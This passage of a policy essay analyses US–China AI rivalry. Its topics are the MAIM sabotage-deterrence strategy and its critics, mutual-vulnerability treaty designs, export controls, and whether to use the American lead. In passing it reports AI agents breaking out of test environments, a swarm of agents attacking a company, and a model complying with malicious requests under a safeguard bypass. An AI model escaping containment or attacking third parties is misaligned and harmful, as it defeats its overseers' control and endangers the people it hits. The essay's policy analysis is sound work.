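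Another remedy is to divide the gains early. The follower can get 3.5 by fighting, and the leader can credibly offer 1.45, so the leader would have to hand over something worth another 2.05 that it could not take back. Shares in American AI companies would not count, since Washington could freeze them, as it and its allies froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Chips on Chinese soil would be harder to recover. They would also make China stronger, which would reassure Beijing but lead Washington to resist. Powell's warning about concessions that affect future bargaining applies if the follower has to give something up, because a follower that accepted a tight cap on its compute would have less power to resist the leader's later demands.

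The leader could also try to bind itself to its promise. In the example, breaking the promise of 0.4 a year would gain the leader 3.5, more than three times a whole year's prize, so the penalty would have to be larger than 3.5. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Penalties that look heavy today may look trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. They also describe a type shift problem. The officials who make a promise leave office, and those who stay may want more as dominance comes within reach. Public promises are a weak remedy, because American voters may not punish a president who breaks his word to a rival and gains by it. Measures that made it technically difficult to attack the follower would be more convincing, but the most promising ones depend on technology that does not exist yet.

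The leader may not have to meet such a high standard, however. Patell and Guest point out that the follower may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use that advantage to threaten another country's survival. If the follower gave each of these an even chance, it would put the danger at one in eight, about half the level that triggers an attack in the example. Reassurance then only has to keep the follower's fear below that level until the follower expects to catch up or gain some other advantage.

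Governments can also reduce the temptation to attack by making an attack less likely to work. RAND recommends spreading AI development across hardened, duplicate data centres so that it doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay that rejects threats of attack as a way to control AI, relies on this kind of resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance. If Debs and Monteiro are right, resilience would also protect a country from an attack based on a false alarm. But a follower that could no longer damage the leader's programme would have one less way to respond if the leader broke an agreement.

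*Towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes preventing the shift in power through a shared AI programme under verifiable international oversight. The leading state would have to give up its lead at the start, in exchange for the other states' promise not to build a rival programme in secret.

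## Can the threat of sabotage stand in for parity?

A follower that fears a decisive lead can, short of war, threaten to disable any project that comes close to creating one. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

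### How the threat would work

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that won the race to build it could develop weapons that no rival could match, and might even disarm other nuclear powers. It could also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. A rival would want to stop the project in either case, so it would not need to work out which was more likely. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure it much, because a well-meaning government can also lose control of its AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that even the leader's allies would have reason to worry.

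A government could act against a rival's AI companies in stages. It would begin by spying on them, which its intelligence agencies do anyway. It could then secretly interfere with the training of a model, launch open cyber attacks on data centres, and finally attack the buildings or their power supply. It could go further still and threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are vulnerable at every stage. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily. Most companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects its rivals to exploit these weaknesses should see little point in trying to dominate.

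*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes ways to keep the threat from causing a panic. Governments would explain in advance which steps they might take, so that a limited act of sabotage would not look like the start of a general war. They would discuss which projects they could not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Governments would avoid fortifying data centres, and would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. They would let each other see more of their AI work, at first through espionage and later through inspections and checks on where chips are.

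The paper presents MAIM both as a description of incentives that already exist and as a policy that governments should adopt. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, criticize the paper for conflating the two. The distinction matters for the criticisms below. If states will try to sabotage each other anyway, showing that sabotage is dangerous does not show that governments can avoid it. The useful question is then whether MAIM's rules would make sabotage less dangerous.

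The logic also applies if China leads. An article that accompanied the paper, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, imagined Beijing ahead and Washington considering its response. In September 2026 the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes made a similar case in a report called "Superpowers and AGI". According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he wants the United States to prepare for China reaching artificial general intelligence first. He would start with infiltration and cyber attacks and treats missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, adds that the report calls for drills. But MAIM also requires the United States to leave its own data centres open to sabotage, and winning support for that in Washington would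 be much harder than winning support for preparing to sabotage a rival.

### How it differs from the nuclear balance

MAIM compares poorly with mutual assured destruction on the four conditions behind the agreements of 1972.

| Condition | Nuclear balance in 1972 | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Each side can do the other unacceptable harm, whatever happens first | Surviving missiles could destroy a society | Sabotage could destroy a project |
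| Further advantage buys little | Extra missiles hardly changed the outcome | A further lead might be decisive, so rivals try to prevent it |
| Both sides can see this | Satellites could count silos | Outsiders can see data centres but not the research inside |
| The balance lasts as long as the agreement | Submarines stayed hidden for decades | The follower must keep its ability to interfere |

The largest difference is timing. A nuclear power can wait until its rival attacks, because its submarines would survive. Under MAIM, the follower has to act before the leader's AI becomes powerful enough to protect itself, so it must rely on a forecast, as in a preventive attack. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses Cold War logic. Peace during the Cold War rested on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas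 MAIM makes readiness to strike first a permanent policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that critics are using the wrong standard when they test it against the assumptions of nuclear theory. They note that nuclear deterrence held even when reality strained those assumptions. They add that MAIM only has to prevent a destabilising project for some years, until governments can replace it with an arrangement that is easier to verify. But the Iranian case shows a strong state holding back a weaker one rather than mutual restraint, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not do the same to American nuclear facilities.

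### False alarms

The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for dominance only if rivals can recognise the bid. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways that recognition could fail. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when China was in fact preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a new model design that put China far ahead.

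Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors. First, chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but algorithms and training data may matter as much. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model built comparatively cheaply. Second, a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can collect and interpret evidence. Third, the work is spread across many companies and sites, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. Fourth, an agency that spies on a rival to judge its progress can use the same access to steal its methods, so the rival will treat both kinds of spying as hostile. Each side would also have a reason to spread false information that made its AI look weaker than it was.

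Even careful governments would make mistakes over a long enough period. Suppose two governments each review the other's AI programme every three months, and each review has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly finding a bid for dominance. Over ten years, each government would hold 40 reviews and have a 55 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The chance that at least one of the two governments would raise a false alarm is 80 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that errors are independent, but they show why rare mistakes matter in a system meant to last for years. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to act on a false alarm and decides to move first.

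Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that planned stages of escalation, inspections and regular talks should reduce the danger. They are right about where the danger comes from, but a declared policy of sabotage adds pressure to act on a mistake, because a government that has promised to act against a bid for dominance will look weak if it sees what seems to be one and waits. Mild first steps, such as a warning, could give the other government time to explain its chip purchases, for example, before anyone attacked a data centre. But a follower that thought it had only weeks might skip those steps. Arnold's objection is therefore strongest in the case of a sudden breakthrough, which is also the case that MAIM most needs to prevent.

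### Unclear red lines

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, tested MAIM against theories of deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for success:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
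3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It is believably able to carry out the threat.
5. It is believably willing to do so.
6. The cost it threatens outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis regards the first three as MAIM's main weakness. AI research becomes automated gradually, so each step the leader takes could be too small to justify an attack. By the time thousands of AI systems were running research on their own, very little time might remain to act. An earlier line is hard to draw because training a model to program well also makes it better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it a great deal after the main training. A foreign government would have to judge a model's current and future abilities from outside.

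Abecassis also finds a circular step in the argument. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs some way of monitoring for violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail on a scale he thinks has no precedent.

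Hendrycks and Khoja make three replies. First, they say most forecasts put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months or years, which would give rivals time to act. Second, monitoring can begin with espionage and improve later. Third, deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber attack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a personal review of this debate by Wildeford's co-author Oscar Delaney, similarly notes that Russia does not know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would lead a member to shoot, but is still restrained by the uncertainty.

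These examples show that a threat can work even when its exact limit is vague, but they all involve an act that the victim would notice. A government knows when its power grid has failed or a foreign jet has crossed its border, and only has to decide how to respond. A follower might not learn until months later that the leader had automated its research.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that early sabotage can show a rival what the saboteur will not tolerate. Elsewhere they say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter. These two claims cannot both apply to the same attack. A company that mistook covert sabotage for an engineering fault would fix the fault and carry on, and its government would not know it had been warned. Sabotage meant as a warning has to be recognisable, which also makes it more likely to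 provoke retaliation.

Mazarr doubts there will be a line, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, in some fields long before others, with no single moment that gives one state dominance. If he is right, the follower needs MAIM less but also has less idea when to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The follower cannot tell in advance which account is correct, so this objection also stands.

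Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Other states could observe these more easily and would have more time to respond. But a line there would rule out all frontier AI development, including work that nobody considers a bid for dominance. The leading state would have to give up far more than under MAIM.

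### Would the follower dare?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat is believable. Mazarr explains in a later essay that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that evidence of a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. The three RAND researchers expect each side to study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, producing what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

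The leading state could also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review said the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe enough cyber attack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be riskier still. Chinese leaders might prefer some chance of American domination to a large chance of nuclear war.

Rehman and colleagues also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are probably right that norms can shift, and cyber operations between great powers are already routine. Attacks on commercial data centres are no longer unthinkable either,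 since TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles have hit Amazon data centres and disrupted American military systems. But a justified threat can still lack credibility, because an American president whose data centres came under attack would face pressure to retaliate whatever Beijing said about self-defence. The RAND objection is therefore strong against missile strikes and weaker against covert interference, which a government can deny.

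In his review, Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and he treats the steps as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected a fierce American response. The 25 per cent also covers only whether threats or sabotage would slow American AI, not whether the resulting standoff would last.

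### Would the sabotage work?

A threat can deter by denial, which convinces a rival that its plan will fail, or by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeded. Threatening to sabotage an AI project is mainly deterrence by denial. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope to keep the project.

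An example with invented figures shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose the leader gains 10 from a decisive lead and 0 from stopping, and loses 1 in wasted investment if it is successfully sabotaged. If the chance that sabotage succeeds is p, racing is worth 10(1 − p) − p, which is better than stopping unless p is above about 91 per cent. If the leader would lose 10 from a successful attack, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. A follower that could not promise near-certain sabotage would therefore be tempted to threaten wider damage, which MIRI warns is the more dangerous kind of deterrence.

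Sabotage probably cannot stop a rival's AI programme with near certainty. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to rebuild damaged data centres or move training elsewhere, perhaps spreading it over many sites. MIRI notes that companies track a model's training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI programmes, which slowed both but stopped neither. He cautions that the sample is limited.

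Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a leader determined to race. The leader would have to divert money from research to protection. It might avoid the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. If it protected its projects and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They also doubt that any state would keep racing against such a response.

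Delay may help the follower more than the critics think, because the follower catches up in the meantime. In Gan's example of a leader six months ahead, a complete six-month halt cuts the lead to about two months. Repeated sabotage that held the leader to half its normal speed would eventually have a similar effect. But this only works if the follower keeps progressing. If sabotage by both sides halved the speed of the leader's progress and of the follower's research and copying, the gap would stay at six months of progress. The follower would also lose access to the leader's models if an attack led Washington to cut off everything Chinese companies could copy.

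A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that stealing the leader's model could count as a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap without destroying anything. Theft would be less likely to start a war than a missile strike. But it would not reduce the danger of losing control of the AI, because a second government would then have the same dangerous system.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to the claim that delay is worthless, but the broader objection that sabotage can't permanently stop a determined state still stands. Sabotage by the follower alone could gain time for a negotiation, but it cannot replace one.

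### Does a growing lead weaken the threat?

MAIM depends on the follower remaining able to interfere, and the leader can use better AI to prevent that. Covert and cyber attacks would probably become less effective first. In the joint American and British tests of July 2026, the strongest American models were far better than Kimi K3 at turning known software flaws into attacks. A leader with such models can find and fix weaknesses in its own data centres before the follower's hackers exploit them.

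Missiles do not depend on AI in the same way. Large data centres are hard to hide, and China could threaten them with missiles even if its models were years behind, unless the United States built defences like those Pimpale expects by the mid-2030s. A growing lead would therefore leave China with only the most dangerous forms of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours mutual deterrence over a race, reaches the same conclusion. If AI projects became very resistant to cyber attack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, and the follower would have to choose between doing nothing and risking nuclear war. The paper describes such deterrence as dangerously unstable.

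Even the data centres that missiles would target could shrink. If the compute needed to train an equally able model falls by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years, and a state could hide those much more easily. Training beyond the current frontier still requires enormous data centres, so a state that hid its work in small ones would normally fall behind a rival that used large ones. But if a particular level of AI is dangerous, a secret project could eventually reach it with far fewer chips than the first project needed.

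The leading state may also try to remove the threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its data centres and makes its progress hard to observe. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff without agreed red lines. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then block the attack, which would let a fast leader defeat MAIM.

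The follower could try to stop the hardening. The same commenter suggests that a state might threaten to attack a large underground data centre during its construction. Such a site would make a clearer red line than an advance in research because it takes a long time to build and is easier to see. However, Beijing would then be threatening war over a data centre that might never be used for anything dangerous.

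The follower therefore has the most leverage while the gap is small, which is also when it has the least reason to use it. If Beijing waited until the lead was plainly becoming decisive, it might be able to threaten only missile strikes. This is another reason for a follower to bargain early, and for a leader that expects to pull ahead to delay. Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a natural route to inspections and agreements, because states are more likely to accept checks when they can already damage each other's projects. That route is available only while both sides can still do that damage.

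### Making data centres vulnerable by treaty

Governments might instead agree to keep their AI vulnerable. Under MAIM, according to Delaney, this would involve remote data centres, company security good enough to stop most thieves but not the best foreign intelligence services, and war plans that give leaders options short of a general conflict. But a gap left open for Chinese intelligence would also be open to Russia, and perhaps to criminals. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for keeping dangerous AI from spreading, so two parts of the strategy conflict.

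Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a US–China slowdown under mutual inspection, includes a more formal version of this threat. Both countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, they could start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they signed. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy what the other had built since the agreement. Each might hold a switch that disabled the other's new chips, or the new data centres might be built in third countries. In that case, the United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, each within easy reach of the other country. Either could then destroy the other's new compute without killing many people or attacking its territory.

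Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerability could make the agreement less stable. Each side might attack early, seize the other's data centres, or destroy them in response to a false alarm. Missile submarines can survive an attack, but these data centres would be valuable and exposed, so their owner would have to use them or lose them. He also objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although their governments would have demands of their own. He reports that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years, so governments would have to expect that someone might use the destruction clause.

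The comparison with submarines leaves out a distinction that mattered in 1972, between vulnerable weapons and vulnerable cities. Vulnerable missiles gave their owner a reason to fire first, before it lost the ability to retaliate. Plan A's vulnerable data centres are more like the cities that the ABM Treaty left undefended. If China destroyed the American data centres in Mongolia, the United States could still destroy the Chinese ones in Canada. Neither side would gain much by striking first, as long as the weapons or switches it needed to retaliate were safe from attack.

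Friedman's objection is stronger if a country's vulnerable data centres also run its cyber defences or military planning. Losing them would weaken its ability to respond, so the pressure to act first would return. Countries would also be more tempted to act on a false alarm than in the nuclear case, because destroying some empty buildings in Mongolia is much less terrible than destroying a city. The limited harm that makes the threat believable also makes it easier to carry out by mistake. If the sabotage relies on a switch, a hacker or a third country hoping to start a quarrel could also set it off.

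Sabotage might also hurt one side more than the other. Suppose the United States has 16 units of compute at signature and China has 1, the ratio that the Institute for Progress estimated for their leading companies. After some years of the agreement they have 100 and 50. If both sides then destroyed everything built since signature, the ratio would return from 2:1 to 16:1. Both would lose a great deal, but China would also lose its progress towards parity in compute, although it could keep any algorithms it had learned. A future American government that regretted letting China catch up would have some reason to let the agreement fail. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by letting China keep some of its new compute out of reach of sabotage, but Washington would probably see this as a second concession, after letting China catch up.

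Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that nobody expects to gain from attacking it. They also draw on the Cold War, but they would protect data centres as governments protected missiles, whereas Plan A would leave them exposed, as cities were. Governments could combine the two approaches by leaving frontier research data centres exposed and protecting those that banks and hospitals depend on. That would work only if operators could not quickly switch chips from one use to the other, or if inspectors could detect the switch in time.

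## Should the leader use its lead before it shrinks?

A leader that expects its advantage to fade may not want an agreement yet. Many American writers on AI argue that the United States should use its lead while it has one, but they propose three different policies. The United States could lock in its lead by denying China advanced chips and access to American models. It could slow down for the sake of safety while it is still ahead. Or it could trade its lead for an agreement while Beijing would still make concessions to get one.

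All three appear in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and he wanted American companies to guard their models and methods from Chinese spies. He argued that a lead of a year or two, unlike a lead of a month or two, would let the United States spend some of that time on safety research at the most dangerous stage. It could then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of AI if they accepted its rules, as it had done with nuclear power. He dismissed a treaty between close rivals because each would fear a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back.

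Amodei made a similar proposal in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published later in 2024. A coalition of democracies would restrict its rivals' access to chips, use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, its rivals would be better off if they stopped competing. In a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Amodei and a co-author told the incoming Trump administration that it had a chance to establish a "historic advantage" (Amodei, 2025).

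The three policies depend on different assumptions.

| Policy | What the leader does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the lead in | Cuts off chips and access to its models | The controls work, and a longer lead produces lasting power |
| Spend it on safety | Slows its own development | The follower does not overtake, and the extra time makes AI safer |
| Trade it for an agreement | Accepts limits in return for concessions | The lead buys more now than it would later |

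### Locking the lead in

The fullest case for this policy is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which compares two imagined futures. In the good one, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China does not match that year's new capabilities until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China makes better use of AI in its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

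The argument starts from computing power. Anthropic expects recursive self-improvement to turn an advantage in chips into a growing advantage in AI, because companies with more chips can run more experiments. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. American law restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese factories lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and cannot make enough of the fast memory AI chips need.

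According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have stayed close by getting round these controls. Some chips are smuggled in, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Chinese companies also rented American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because the law covered sales of chips but not remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend it to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Anthropic also wants Congress to clarify that unauthorised distillation is illegal. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported in July that the company was urging tighter export controls because distillation was rapidly closing the gap.

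Anthropic gives two main reasons why a few more months matter. One is military. If a Chinese company had been first to build Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and combines them into attacks, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. The other is that a close race gives companies a reason to skip safety tests and governments a reason to avoid regulation. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

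Anthropic would gain commercially from the controls it recommends. It competes with these companies, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. But the Institute for Progress's estimates independently support Anthropic's claim that compute gives the United States a large potential lead, and some Chinese executives say the same. One called the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge".

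The idea that the United States could lock in a lead is the weaker part of the case. Anthropic itself says that the competition has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. If so, a 24-month lead in 2028 would need defending in 2029. Anthropic also doesn't say how large the lead would have to be for Washington to stop widening it. Qian fears that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

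### Spending the lead on safety

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for slower AI development but not a halt. Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of 2023. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

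Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so he wants to keep that lead "as large as possible". The lead in released models is currently estimated at four to nine months, less than the year or two he hopes to gain. It would be long enough if it grew to the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's good scenario, so locking in the lead and then using it to slow down are two stages of one plan. The plan could also work if China slowed down, either by agreement or because it had less American work to copy.

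In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has a large enough lead to start pacing now. He defines pacing as running frontier research below full speed, for example by capping the compute companies spend on it, while they continue to sell AI to customers. He puts the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1, lower than the institute's estimate of 16 to 1 for the leading companies.

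1. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, because some work has to happen in sequence, so the company might do research 1.9 times as fast. This is roughly the square root of 3.5.
2. The American company could therefore match Chinese research with a fraction of its chips, or spend twice as much compute on research as China and still pull ahead.
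3. The rest could go to safety, security and customers. If China has 1 unit of compute and puts half into research, it has 0.5 left to run its models. The United States, with 9 units, could match that research and have 8.5 left, or 17 times as much.

The third step counts only one American research effort. If four companies each matched the Chinese one, the United States would have 7 units left, still 14 times as much as China. Parrack treats this as insurance, since a country that had lost its lead in quality could still run many more AI workers and defenders than its rival. But more copies make up for lower quality only when the models are similar. Nine times as many copies of Kimi K3 would probably not have helped much with the browser attacks that it never completed in the joint American and British tests.

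Parrack also argues that slowing down may lose the leader little time. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents broke out of their test environments, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. He adds that the American lead is partly an illusion until companies can keep foreign intelligence services from stealing their models, because a theft could erase much of it overnight. If so, a slowdown that companies used to improve security could protect more of the lead than it gave up.

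Some safety rules barely slow development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) points out that the main American bills of that year, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly required the largest companies to disclose information such as what they forbid their models to do. Opponents who say every rule helps China are therefore exaggerating. The limits on research speed that Amodei now wants would slow development much more.

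### Trading the lead for an agreement

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead, partly to buy time and partly to increase American leverage in international negotiations. They also recommend developing technology to check agreements between countries that distrust each other. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage. Neither explains when the leader should stop building leverage and use it.

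Whether the leader should use its lead now depends on whether the lead is likely to grow or shrink. Suppose a deal today would be worth 5 to the leader, while a deal in a year would be worth 8 if the lead has grown but only 2 if it has shrunk. Waiting is then better only if the lead is more likely to grow than to shrink. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that an accident or an attack ruins the negotiations during the year, the chance of growth has to exceed about 59 per cent.

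The follower has the opposite incentive, so a deal is easiest when each government fears that its relative position will worsen. Some people in both countries seemed to have this fear in 2026. American officials warned that China was catching up, while executives at leading Chinese companies worried that a shortage of chips would leave them further behind. But Chinese officials and state media, whose views matter more in a negotiation, said that export controls were futile.

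In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) described his aim as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". This would keep chips, which China wants badly, out of the bargain. The United States could still offer to slow its own AI development. If China fears what the United States will become, it might value that offer more than chips, but only if it could verify the slowdown.

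### The Trump administration's position

President Donald Trump wants to keep the lead rather than use it to slow down. According to a Reuters report relayed in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he opposed calls to slow development and said that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours.

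The Trump administration has not done all it could to secure the American lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September 2026 that Trump had kept controls on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking equipment, but was open to selling China Nvidia's less advanced H200. The government had also held back from harsher measures against smuggling and from sanctions on Chinese companies found distilling American models. Beijing has leverage because it can restrict exports of the rare earths used in precision-guided missiles and drones. Washington tightened its rules on chip rental later in the autumn, but each new restriction could endanger the truce in which Beijing guaranteed rare earth supplies in return for lower tariffs.

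So the Trump administration is already trading part of the US lead in chips, but for minerals and calm in the trade war. The exchange includes no limits on AI beyond first steps towards a channel for reporting AI incidents. The administration shares Amodei's view of why the lead matters and disagrees with him mainly about slowing down.

### A lead in what, and for how long?

Anyone who wants to use the lead assumes that it exists, that it will shrink without action, that the leader can turn it into something lasting, and that the rival cannot prevent this. The gap in benchmark scores is real, but Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the lead consists of beyond that. A drone fleet, for example, needs minerals, components, engineers and trained units as well as good software. In his view, a lead matters when it creates a specific difference in what one side can do to the other,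 such as cyber attacks that the victim can neither detect nor recover from. He would ask whether such an advantage works outside tests, survives countermeasures and lasts beyond the next model release.

Anthropic accepts part of this. It divides the competition into the quality of models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability during the economic changes AI brings. It thinks China could make up for weaker models by using them faster and more widely. It also argues that new military capabilities can reach the field in weeks. That is plausible for software that finds security flaws, but much less so for drones, which have to be manufactured.

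Qian, by contrast, thinks Americans give China's other strengths too much weight. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power plants cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Bauschard and Qian can both be right, because factories and electricity affect how powerful China would be with AI as good as America's, but they would not let China overtake American models during a slowdown of a year or two.

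The lead is also less certain to shrink than the question assumes. Anthropic warns of a closing window but also reports that the gap in compute is widening. Both can be true if smuggling, rental and distillation keep China close, but then the window depends mainly on American enforcement, and stricter enforcement could reopen it. A leader has less need to hurry if its compute advantage is growing than if that advantage is bound to disappear.

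### What the American atomic monopoly bought

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many Americans expected to lose that advantage. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, said the West would be more likely to reach a lasting settlement if it made its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Some American officers went further. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 and influenced planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal.

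The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than the government expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came the next month. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), named after an advantage that loses value with time, follows the debate about using the American lead from 1949 to 1954. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, predicted that the Soviet Union would have enough bombs by 1954 to do the United States grave damage. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. The Air Force then suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, after he said he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

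Trachtenberg shows that senior officials took preventive war more seriously than historians had assumed. Even Eisenhower wondered in a private note in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. But NSC-68 had already rejected a preventive attack, and Eisenhower's government formally ruled one out in 1954.

The monopoly brought the United States much less than Churchill hoped.

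- *Few bombs.* The United States had about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, none of them assembled. A military committee reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union.
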